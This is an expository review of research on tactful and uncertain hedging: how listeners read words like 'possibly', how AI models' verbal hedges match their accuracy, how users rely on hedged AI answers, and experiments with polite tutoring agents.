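In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked whether tact could explain the severity bias, the tendency to infer a higher probability from the same word when the outcome is worse. The bias can do harm, since a patient who overestimates the chance of a serious side effect may refuse the right treatment. The psychologists Weber and Hilton had suggested in 1990 that severe events draw people's attention to higher probabilities, a "worry effect". Bonnefon and Villejoubert proposed instead that worse news threatens the patient's face more, so more patients suspect the doctor of softening it.

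In one experiment, 810 adults in France imagined their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, so a difference in base rates could not explain the results. For each condition, participants rated ten percentages according to what they thought the doctor believed. They then said whether the doctor had said "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful.

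| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took the word as tact | 17.4% | 60% |
| Average peak among those who saw tact | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Average peak among those who saw doubt | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Average peak among everyone | 0.59 | 0.67 |

People who chose the same reading gave much the same probability for both conditions, but the share who chose each reading differed between the conditions. If only 17.4% had read "possible deafness" as tactful, the average peak for deafness would have been about 0.58 (0.174 × 0.74 + 0.826 × 0.55), and the severity bias would have disappeared.

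It did disappear among the 295 people who saw doubt in both cases. Their average peaks were 0.57 for insomnia and 0.56 for deafness. This is hard to reconcile with the worry effect, which should have raised these people's estimates for deafness too.

The main weakness is that participants chose a reading themselves after rating the percentages. Someone who already believed that the doctor expected deafness could have picked "tact" to explain that belief. Some of the 295 may also have given the same answers twice. Bonnefon and Villejoubert excluded another 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness. That made the analysis clearer, but these people could have provided a useful test, because the theory predicts the opposite bias for them.

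It is also uncertain how far the finding extends to other softening words. "Some people hated your talk" normally implies that not everyone did, and earlier experiments found that listeners draw this inference less often when the news threatens their face. Terkourafi, Weissman and Roy (2020) failed to replicate that result for "some" and "or". Mazzarella and colleagues suggest that listeners may still take "some" to imply "not everyone" but not believe it, because they think the speaker is being kind rather than strictly honest. If the same applies to "possibly", a patient could infer a high probability and also trust the doctor's frankness less.

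### Whether speakers hedge out of tact

Listeners are right to adjust for tact only if speakers understate bad news. Juanchich and Sirota (2013), in *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, told people to be informative, tactful or cautious when describing a risk. Those told to be tactful or cautious chose weaker phrases than those told to be informative. However, people may not speak this tactfully without being told to.

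Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, let speakers choose the phrase themselves. They asked 132 Americans to imagine two friends, one who had just bought a used car and one who had put all his savings into shares. Participants took the part of a speaker who believed there was a 50% chance that the car would break down or that the shares would lose their value. They chose one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", with "evenly probable" in the middle, and were asked to explain their choice only afterwards.

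Across the two scenarios, speakers said in 136 of the 264 answers that they had wanted to communicate the probability they had in mind. In 69 they had wanted to be tactful, and in 41 they had wanted to be cautious in case they were wrong. In the other 18 they gave reasons of their own.

| Reason given | Understated the risk | Chose "evenly probable" | Overstated the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To inform | 10% | 56% | 35% |
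| To be tactful | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Tactful speakers understated the risk about four times as often as informative ones, as politeness theory predicts. But almost a third of the tactful speakers overstated it, so a listener who always adjusts a tactful statement upwards will sometimes make the error worse. Sirota and Juanchich also asked each participant what percentage each phrase meant to them. On that measure, informative speakers conveyed an average risk of about 57%, and tactful ones about 7 points less, which is closer to the 50% they were supposed to express.

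Listeners may also adjust too much for tact. In the doctor experiment, people who read the hedge as tact inferred a probability 14 to 19 points higher than people who read it as doubt. That is about twice the amount by which tactful speakers in this study lowered the probability they expressed. The comparison is rough because the words, situations and countries differed.

### Letters from an imaginary specialist

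The speakers in both of these studies had to choose from a list, so they could be tactful only by changing the probability. In real life they could have apologised or offered to help look for a better car. Clelland and Haigh (2023), in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, let people use their own words. They analysed 200 letters by participants with no experience as health professionals, who wrote as a medical specialist reporting a life-altering diagnosis, such as multiple sclerosis. Half of the instructions described the specialist as certain and half as uncertain. Each letter was addressed to either the patient, which poses a greater threat to face, or the patient's family doctor.

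Writers who were uncertain of the diagnosis used an average of 5.58 hedges, and those who were certain used 2.97. Writers used only slightly more hedges when writing to the patient than to the doctor, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). They did use more expressions such as "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", averaging 1.24 in letters to patients and 0.43 in letters to doctors. Letters to patients were also about 25% longer, so even a real increase in hedges would not necessarily mean more hedges per sentence. When the diagnosis was uncertain, writing to the patient took over nine minutes on average, and writing to the doctor took seven. Clelland and Haigh suggest that conveying doubt and being tactful at the same time is harder than doing either alone.

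Another 200 people each read one letter and estimated the probability that the patient had the disease. They gave lower estimates when the writer had been uncertain (63% against 70%), but the estimates did not differ significantly by addressee, so the additional apologies and explanations did not make the diagnosis noticeably less clear. Even 70% is surprisingly low for letters by writers who were supposed to be certain. The three or so hedges in their typical letter may have lowered the estimate, though readers may also doubt any specialist.

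These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they appear to, because Clelland and Haigh counted hedges, whereas Sirota and Juanchich measured how high a probability speakers expressed. A writer who replaces "probably" with "possibly" weakens the claim without adding a hedge. But if many writers had done this for patients, readers should have given those letters lower probabilities, and they did not. The experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized effects, so it may have missed a small one.

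The setting probably matters too. Someone writing a letter has time to think of a kind opening sentence, but someone talking to a friend may just say "maybe". Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a study of American English speakers by Youmans in which 39% of probability terms served to manage face rather than to express likelihood. So people do hedge out of tact, but they seem to prefer other ways of softening bad news when they can choose their words freely and have time to think. The doctor experiment suggests that many readers would still suspect a writer of being tactful when the writer uses "possibly" only to express likelihood.

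### Hedges that keep a speaker persuasive

Speakers also worry that hedging will make people ignore them. Oba and Berger, in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, argue that earlier studies disagreed about whether it does because they treated all hedges alike. In six studies, they examined differences in the likelihood that hedges suggest, which is higher for "probably" than for "possibly", and in whether hedges take a personal perspective ("it seems to me") or a general one ("it seems").

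In two of the studies, participants read a comment, supposedly from an earlier participant, that recommended one of two articles, and then chose which article to read. Following the recommendation meant reading for longer for the same pay.

| Study | Wording of the recommendation | Chose the recommended article |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| Likelihood | "I believe this will be…" | 63% |
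| Likelihood | "I guess this will be…" | 20% |
| Perspective | "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| Perspective | "Looks to me like this will be…" | 63% |
| Perspective | "Looks like this will be…" | 44% |

The drop from "I believe" to "I guess" is large. The evidence for an effect of perspective is weaker here, because the difference between "looks to me like" and "looks like" was not significant (p = 0.10). But in a study of 400 people shopping for products such as blenders, both likelihood and perspective had clear effects. On a seven-point scale of persuasion, hedges that suggested a higher likelihood averaged 4.91, against 4.25 for those that suggested a lower one, and personal hedges averaged 4.86, against 4.38 for impersonal ones. In both cases, the more persuasive hedges also made the speaker seem more confident, which Oba and Berger think explains the effect.

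The speaker's expertise also affected how persuasive the wording was. "Almost certainly, this car is in good shape" was more persuasive than "It feels like this car is in good shape" when a trusted mechanic said it, but not when the speaker knew little about cars. Diners found "I feel like this is an excellent choice" more persuasive than "It feels like…" from an experienced server, and the difference was smaller for a new server.

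In a study of football predictions, *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017), readers judged an expert more knowledgeable for saying "I am almost certain" than "It is almost certain", but judged a novice less knowledgeable for it. The pronoun did not change the probability they inferred. This experiment had only 81 participants, all psychology students, so it is weak evidence that novices should avoid "I". It suggests that a personal hedge can change how people see the speaker without telling them more about the odds.

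Persuasion is also the wrong goal for an explanation, because an honest explainer who is unsure should want readers to be less convinced. If "I believe" persuades people as much as a flat statement, it may have failed to convey any doubt. Oba and Berger did not test whether people followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Each group also had only about 37 people, so the two identical figures of 63% don't rule out a real difference of 20 points.

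### Keeping doubt and tact apart

People can use the same hedge to express real doubt or to be polite about something they are sure of. When "possibly" was applied to deafness, readers who took it as doubt inferred a probability of 55% on average, while those who took it as tact inferred 74%.

| What the speaker believes | Reader who sees doubt | Reader who sees tact |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, honestly hedged | Correct | 19 points too high |
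| 100%, politely hedged | 45 points too low | 26 points too low |

In this illustration, the polite hedge misleads even a reader who recognises it as polite. Habitually hedging corrections could do more lasting damage. Bonnefon and Villejoubert suggested in 2005 that a manager whose subordinates politely hedge every correction may mistake the hedges for real doubt and become overconfident. They did not test this, but a user whose assistant hedges every correction could become overconfident in the same way.

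An assistant could avoid this ambiguity in at least three ways:

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Give a number | "There's about a 30% chance that you have flu rather than a cold." |
| State the reason for the doubt | "This may be flu. The symptoms are too similar for me to tell." |
| Put the tact elsewhere | "I'm sorry you're feeling ill. Antibiotics don't work on colds." |

Replacing "possibly" with a number makes a statement less vague, but listeners may still suspect that the speaker is being tactful. Sirota and Juanchich (2012), in *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, report four experiments with statements such as "there is a 50% probability that your stocks will lose their value". They varied how polite listeners would expect the speaker to be, for example by describing the speaker as blunt or tactful. Some listeners took "50%" or "1 chance in 3" as a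 way of softening the news, and they perceived a different risk from those who did not. A number can also give a false impression of precision, as "30%" will if the assistant has no good way to estimate the chance of flu.

Stating the reason for doubt makes the doubt easier to recognise as real. If an assistant explains that flu symptoms overlap with those of other illnesses, the user can see why anyone would be unsure, and also what would settle the question, such as a flu test. The closest of these experiments compared "I am uncertain" with "It is uncertain", but a pronoun only hints at where the doubt comes from, so the experiment cannot show how readers would respond to a full explanation.

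Clelland and Haigh's letters offer some support for expressing tact outside the probability words. Writers apologised more to patients, and readers' estimates of the probability stayed about the same. But the researchers compared whole letters rather than varying the apologies alone. The readers were also judging someone else's diagnosis, so they may have been less alert to tact than a patient would be.

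An apology could make an honest hedge more ambiguous. *Some but not all dispreferred turn markers help to interpret scalar terms* reports eight experiments on cues that come just before a polite statement such as "some people hated your idea". A long pause helped listeners interpret the statement more than "Well" did, apparently because it prepared them for bad news. Typed answers have no equivalent pause, but the first word of "Unfortunately, you may have flu" might have a similar effect and lead the reader to take "may" as tact rather than doubt. An assistant that is unsure could express sympathy in one sentence and explain its doubt in another. It can keep the sympathy and leave out the hedge when there is no doubt, for example when explaining that antibiotics don't cure colds.

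## Expressed uncertainty in AI answers and its effect on trust

An assistant can hedge only its doubtful answers if it can tell which ones they are. If "possibly" appears as often in its right answers as in its wrong ones, a user who relies on the word to decide what to double-check will choose more or less at random. So it matters how well models' hedges predict their mistakes, as well as how people respond to the hedges.

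### Calibration of verbal hedges

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions in three kinds of wording, and a survey has shown how much confidence readers hear in each.

| Wording | Answers | Confidence readers hear | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 60 | 95% | 45 (75%) | 20 points |
| "Probably" | 30 | 70% | 18 (60%) | 10 points |
| "Possibly" | 10 | 50% | 5 (50%) | None |

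The assistant is well calibrated when it uses "possibly" and overconfident when it doesn't hedge. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by share of answers: 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 15 points, or 0.15.

An assistant can have a low calibration error even if its wording doesn't help readers tell which answers to check. The assistant in the table is right 68 times out of 100, so it could reduce its error to zero by attaching to every answer a phrase that readers take to mean 68%. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. This assistant scores 0.60, while one that expresses the same confidence in every answer scores 0.5, the same as chance.

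Chat models from 2023 hedged very little. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice exam questions. Without special instructions, only 5% of the answers expressed certainty or doubt. Instructions to express one or the other raised this to 65%, but most of the models then favoured certainty. Answers that expressed certainty were right more often than hedged answers (53% compared with 32%, where guessing would have scored 25%), but almost half of them were still wrong.

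Training on human preferences seems to be part of the cause. In the GPT-3 family, the earlier versions produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the version trained on people's ratings produced more expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human ratings used to train it showed a much smaller bias, with hedges in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters may have rejected some of the hedged texts for errors rather than tone, since hedged answers are also wrong more often.

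### Hedging in newer models

Many models available in 2025 still hedged badly by default. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked online annotators to rate how confident thousands of sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. They trained a small model on these ratings and used it to score how confident other models sounded when answering SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They tested each model with the question alone and with an added instruction to hedge when uncertain.

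| Model | Calibration error, bare question | Calibration error, told to hedge | AUROC, bare question | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but barely helped GPT-5. GPT-5's hedging did improve when it could reason more before answering.

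Typical users would probably see smaller errors, because these questions are so hard. GPT-5 mini answered only about 20% of them correctly. On NQ-Open, where it answered nearly 60% correctly, its calibration error with a bare question was 0.25, compared with 0.48 on the harder questions. The scores also hide disagreement among readers. Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for each level of confidence, and they acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% confidence to one person and 70% to another.

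Users rarely tell an assistant to hedge, so the researchers also tried to make good hedging the default in a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it each of 200 questions ten times and used the disagreement among its answers to estimate its confidence. Then they trained it on answers worded to match that confidence. On NQ-Open, its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA, the error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, and telling the original model to hedge worked slightly better.

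### Whether hedges reflect the model's own confidence

A model can be sure of a mistake, and its wording may then reflect its confidence perfectly while misleading the user. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, studied this match between wording and internal confidence, which they call faithful calibration. To estimate a model's confidence in a claim, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and counted how many were consistent with it. A second AI model rated how decisively the original answer stated the claim, from 0 to 1. The score for an answer is

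faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

Suppose a model's answer includes the unhedged claim that a politician was born in 1961, but only 12 of the model's 20 other answers give that year. The model's confidence is 0.6 and the claim's decisiveness is 1, so the claim scores 0.6. "Probably born in 1961" might have a decisiveness of 0.7, which would raise the score to 0.9.

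A model's overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that is always completely decisive gets about 0.5. The 16 models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models such as Llama 3.3 70B, averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions when given no instruction to express uncertainty. When the researchers picked the best of several simple instructions for each set, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

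Liu and colleagues' own method did better. It uses a longer system prompt, written by another AI model, that describes the assistant as a good judge of its own certainty and gives examples of hedges. On one set of questions, GPT-4o mini scored 0.75 with this prompt, up from 0.57 with a simple instruction. They call the description of self-awareness crucial, but prompts without it still scored 0.68 or 0.69, so most of the gain seems to come from showing the model how to hedge.

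A model that hedges differently from people could still be useful if it hedged consistently, because readers could learn what each hedge meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency. For each hedge, they averaged the model's estimated confidence in the sentences that contained it. GPT-5's averages predicted its confidence in new sentences from the same set of questions to within 0.11, but were off by 0.26 on other sets.

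The averages for different hedges were also close. For most models, the wordings ranked in a similar order across question sets, but largely because unhedged sentences tended to rank at the top. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can therefore learn something from whether one of these models hedges at all, but much less from whether it writes "probably" or "possibly".

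A model that is given a probability may still choose the wrong word for it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, mostly small ones but also GPT-5.4, the output of an imaginary forecasting system. The models described how likely an event was with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and then described how certain the forecast was. They usually chose the same phrase when given the same input, but their choices did not reliably rise and fall with the numbers, especially for certainty. Giving them the key statistics directly did not solve the problem.

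The result for certainty may be partly an artefact of the scoring, which penalised models that did not use every phrase from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". Even the vaguest forecasts had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so a model could reasonably have called every forecast "highly certain" and still scored badly.

### What people do with a hedge

Zhou and colleagues first tested how people react to hedges alone. They showed 25 people in the United States questions about the capitals of little-known countries, along with only the opening words of an AI agent's answer. Participants chose between relying on the agent and looking the answer up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or made a plain statement, and about 10% of the time when it hedged. People apparently take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

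The drop from 90% to 10% is far larger than a hedge is likely to cause in ordinary use. Participants had only the wording to go on, and choosing to look something up took no effort because they never actually had to look it up.

The experiment in Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, was more realistic. The researchers asked 404 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to sources, and half of these answers were wrong. The three groups differed in the hedges:

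- One group saw no hedges.
- One saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…"
- One saw impersonal hedges on half of the answers, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems…"

People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the system's answers, and agreed with them less often, than people who saw no hedges. They also got more of the questions right. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

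The gain in accuracy is surprising, because the researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge. A hedge therefore gave no clue as to whether that particular answer was wrong. With two possible answers to each question, and an AI that is right half the time,

share of correct decisions = ½ + ½ × (agreement with right answers − agreement with wrong answers)

If half the answers are right, someone who agrees with 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones makes correct decisions 50% of the time, as does someone who agrees with 60% of each. Becoming equally more sceptical of right and wrong answers would therefore not have improved people's decisions, so first-person hedges can have helped only by widening the difference between the two rates. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues is consistent with this, as it attributes the gain to people following fewer wrong answers,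 although they still followed some. The hedges could not show which answers were wrong, but they may have prompted people to check other sources that did.

### Trust, reliance and better decisions

Lower trust, lower reliance and better decisions can occur separately, although discussions of hedging often treat them as one result. All three occurred together in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Reliance can change while trust stays the same. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday choices such as buying earbuds or finding a flat. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within one week. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences.

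| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Ratings of general trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The questions made people accept more recommendations, both correct and faulty, and the gap between the two acceptance rates hardly changed (22 points without questions, 24 with them). This experiment tested asking questions, not hedging, but it shows that a survey about trust can miss a large change in behaviour.

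Trust can also fall without any improvement in judgment. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 US adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some versions showed a label (high or low confidence) or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others put the cue into words, such as "not all the sources I checked agree on this information", next to icons for the sources. Participants rated the answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

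Answers with high-confidence cues received an average rating of 3.77, and those with low-confidence cues received 3.62. People had some ability to spot errors, since correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. But the cues did not significantly interact with correctness, so low-confidence cues seem to have lowered ratings of correct and incorrect answers alike. The effect was small, and answers with low-confidence cues still averaged above the middle of the scale.

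Percentages earned the lowest trust of all the designs, significantly lower than the plain "high" and "low" labels. Warren and colleagues had also interviewed eight AI users about such cues. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, others as the share of it that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Giving a number instead of "possibly" may therefore replace one ambiguity with another unless the assistant explains what the number measures.

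### Hedging every answer

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user follows 90% of them if none are hedged and 60% if all are. If the assistant hedges only 25 answers, including 15 of the 20 wrong ones, the user follows 30% of the hedged answers and 90% of the rest.

| Hedges | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are right |
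|---|---|---|---|
| On no answers | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| On every answer | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| On 25 answers | 66 | 9 | 88% |

Hedging every answer lowers reliance by a third, and would probably lower ratings of trust too. The user avoids six errors but also misses 24 right answers, and the answers they still follow are no more likely to be right than before. With selective hedging, the user avoids nine errors and misses only six right answers. This works only because the hedges fall mainly on wrong answers, and the AUROC figures suggest that many models could not target their hedges this way without special instructions.

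Standard caveats, like hedges on every answer, don't help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, both the correct drug answer and the incorrect one, which gave a starting dose five times too high, ended with the sensible advice to consult a healthcare professional.

Indiscriminate hedging can still improve decisions if it leads people to check, as it may have done for the medical questions. Whether it does so overall depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose hedges cut people's agreement with wrong answers from 80% to 60%, and with right ones only from 90% to 85%. On yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a right answer means choosing the wrong one, the results would be:

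| How often the AI is right | Correct decisions without hedges | Correct decisions with hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 76% | 76% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 82.8% |

Hedges that help when an AI is wrong half the time do harm when it is nearly always right. Kim and colleagues needed many wrong answers to study overreliance, so their result is poor support for adding "I'm not sure" to the answers of an assistant that seldom makes mistakes on the topic.

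### Whether hedging costs credibility

Developers who worry that users will think less of an assistant that admits doubt are partly right. First-person hedges made people less confident in the medical answers, and low-confidence cues lowered ratings of accuracy, though only by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Losing some credibility is also appropriate when an answer is doubtful.

A moderate amount of hedging may even increase trust. *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025) simulated AI help in the word-guessing game Codenames with 156 people. A medium level of expressed uncertainty led to more trust, higher satisfaction and better performance than a high or low level, whether or not the AI was accurate. Guesses in this game are seldom certain, so a medium level may have suited the task. The result is also slightly worrying, because wording that increases people's trust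 in an inaccurate assistant does not help them use it well.

Human judges preferred answers written with Liu and colleagues' longer prompt to answers written with a simple instruction to express uncertainty, with a win rate of 83%. This suggests that people value hedges that fit the answer. It cannot show whether they prefer hedged answers to unhedged ones, because the models had instructions to hedge in both cases.

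Confident errors can also damage trust. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said of a high-confidence answer that turned out wrong, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Actual users may be more forgiving. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among those who used chatbots, 49% said AI errors had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss.

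When Warren and colleagues' participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence cues and 0.41 after low-confidence ones. The researchers take the harsher reaction to confident errors as a reason to be cautious about expressing confidence. But confident answers had generally made a better impression at first, so the larger drop does not show that people ended up trusting the confident chatbot less.

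Zhou and colleagues found clearer evidence of lasting damage when they turned their trivia task into a game of 50 rounds. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for choosing to look the answer up. After each round, they learned whether they had chosen well. Each version of the game had 25 new players.

| Agent's wording | Good decisions in the early, misleading rounds | Good decisions in the later, accurate rounds |
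|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: certain about five wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident: hedged five right answers | 66% | 98% |

With an agent whose hedges were accurate throughout, players made good decisions 97% of the time. Needless hedges at the start hurt decisions more than early overconfidence did, but players recovered completely once the wording became accurate. Players who started with an overconfident agent never fully recovered, and they began relying more often on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. The groups were small, and the researchers had excluded the worst-scoring fifth of players. Still, the results suggest that users recover more easily from too many hedges than from too few. These players were paid to keep going, so the results don't show that users of a real assistant would put up with the extra hedges.

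### First-person hedges from people and from AI

Kim and colleagues chose their two kinds of hedge partly because Oba and Berger had found that human speakers are more persuasive when they hedge in the first person. In the medical experiment, only the first-person hedges clearly reduced agreement. This contrast may not show that "I" makes people sound more convincing and machines less so.

The phrases were not equivalent, however. "Looks to me like this will be a great article" presents a claim as the speaker's opinion, while "I'm not sure, but" expresses doubt before the claim begins. In Oba and Berger's own study, "I guess" had done badly even though it is in the first person.

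The impersonal wording also changes what the doubt is about, since "There is uncertainty" can mean that doctors disagree, in which case another website may be no more helpful. "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about this particular system's answer, which gives the user a reason to look elsewhere. This could explain why the first-person wording improved accuracy more, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Finding a significant effect for one wording and not the other also does not prove that their effects differ.

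The effect of "I think" may also depend on who is speaking. In Juanchich and colleagues' football study, using "I" helped the expert and hurt the novice, so users who regard an assistant as an expert could react differently to its "I think" than users who regard it as a novice. A fairer comparison would show people sentences that differ only in whether they use "I think" or "it seems", and attribute half of them to a doctor and half to an AI.

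## Experiments with polite and direct tutors

Researchers can use tutoring software to test whether politeness helps people learn, not just whether they like it. They give students the same correction in polite or direct wording and then test them. Most of these experiments date from the 2000s, well before tutors built on language models, and their results conflict.

### Turning politeness theory into feedback

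The first of these experiments grew out of recordings of an expert human tutor helping students with the Virtual Factory Teaching System, a website on which engineering students model factories. The tutor rarely gave direct orders. Instead, the tutor typically said things like "Run your factory, that's what I'd do", or suggested what "we" could do next, although the student did all the work.

Wang, Johnson and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Polite Interaction Tactics for Pedagogical Agents*, explain this habit with Brown and Levinson's theory. "You didn't save your factory. Save it now" threatens positive face by criticising the student and negative face by giving an order. "Do you want to save the factory now?" leaves the student a choice, and "How about if we save our factory now?" makes the job a shared one. The researchers sorted the tutor's remarks into eight tactics and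 wrote sentence templates for each, so a program could give the same advice at different levels of politeness.

To find out how polite the templates sounded, they asked 47 students in California to rate examples from 1 to 7. One scale measured respect for the user's choices (negative politeness) and the other a feeling of working with the user (positive politeness). Johnson, Mayer and colleagues, in *Cross-Cultural Evaluation of Politeness in Tactics for Pedagogical Agents*, then had 83 students in Augsburg rate German translations. These are the averages for five of the 16 sentences:

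| Sentence | Respect for choices, US | Respect for choices, Germany | Working together, US | Working together, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Click the ENTER button." | 1.75 | 1.42 | 2.53 | 3.04 |
| "The system is asking you to click the ENTER button." | 2.72 | 2.70 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| "Let's click the ENTER button." | 3.34 | 1.93 | 5.17 | 4.87 |
| "You may want to click the ENTER button." | 4.51 | 4.06 | 4.83 | 4.48 |
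| "Do you want to click the ENTER button?" | 5.85 | 5.49 | 4.11 | 4.83 |

Across all 16 sentences, the two countries' ratings correlated at 0.89 for respect and 0.93 for working together. The main exception was "Let's click the ENTER button", which the Germans rated almost as disrespectful of their choices as the plain order. Johnson and colleagues think the German version sounds patronising, like an English-speaking adult telling a child "let's go to bed now".

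The researchers also expected a difference between the familiar "du" and the formal "Sie", the German words for "you", but the ratings were nearly identical. Each student saw only one form and no description of the situation, so they could imagine a setting in which it was normal. A student who expects "Sie" and gets "du" might react differently.

Two groups of university students mostly agreed about which sentences sound polite, but ratings like these don't measure whether anyone learns more from the polite ones. Among the American raters, people who used computers a lot were more tolerant of blunt messages than novices were.

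### The factory experiments

To measure learning, the researchers used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which a hidden person runs what participants take to be a machine. A human tutor in another room watched a copy of the student's screen and decided when to step in and what to tell the student. The program then worded the message according to a politeness setting, and an animated character spoke it in a synthetic voice. The setting varied from moderate to high for half of the students and stayed at the minimum for the rest.

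This design let the researchers test a responsive tutor without building one, and it prevented the tutor from improvising kinder wording. But the tutor's screen displayed the politeness setting, so the tutor could probably tell which version a student was getting and might have unintentionally helped the two groups differently.

The abstract of the 2005 pilot lists seventeen students, but the results come from eleven, all men who studied or worked in engineering. Both groups averaged 13 out of 18 on the easy test questions. On the difficult ones, the polite group averaged 10.5 out of 17 and the direct group 8.8. Wang and colleagues call these results tentative because of the sample size.

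The larger study appeared as a journal article, *The politeness effect* (2008). In an earlier conference paper with a similar title, Wang, Johnson and colleagues report that 51 students took part, apparently including those from the pilot. They analysed results from 37 of them. The 20 students with the polite tutor averaged 19.45, and the 17 with the direct tutor averaged 15.65 (p = 0.040). The difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a change of wording.

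There are two reasons to suspect that the measured effect is too large. First, the researchers excluded students who had technical problems, students with very extreme personality profiles and students who could do the task without help. Excluding students who barely needed the tutor is understandable, but it means the result applies only to students who needed it. Second, with groups this small, a gap of less than about 3.6 points would not have been statistically significant, so if the true effect was modest, only an overestimate of it could have been significant.

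The polite tutor was not much more popular than the direct one. The published averages imply that 12 of the 20 students with the polite tutor said they liked it, compared with 8 of the 17 with the direct tutor. About 60% of each group (12 and 10 students) wanted to work with their tutor again. So if politeness did improve the scores, it probably wasn't by making students like the tutor more. In interviews, some students in the pilot had said that software couldn't "be friendly".

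### Which learners gained most

According to its abstract, *The politeness effect* found larger gains among students who preferred indirect feedback, had less computer experience or had no engineering background. The conference paper gives averages for these groups and for students who received a lot of feedback. The last column of this table is calculated by subtracting those averages.

| Students | Polite tutor | Direct tutor | Gap | Gap among all other students |
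|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred indirect help (13) | 20.4 | 13.0 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| No engineering background (28) | 18.8 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Received 20 or more comments (26) | 18.2 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Average computer skills (19) | 18.4 | 14.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The scores don't support the claim about computer experience. All but one of the other 18 students rated their computer skills above average, and the gap among them was just as large. Wang and colleagues had relied on whether the gap within each group was significant, which depends heavily on the group's size.

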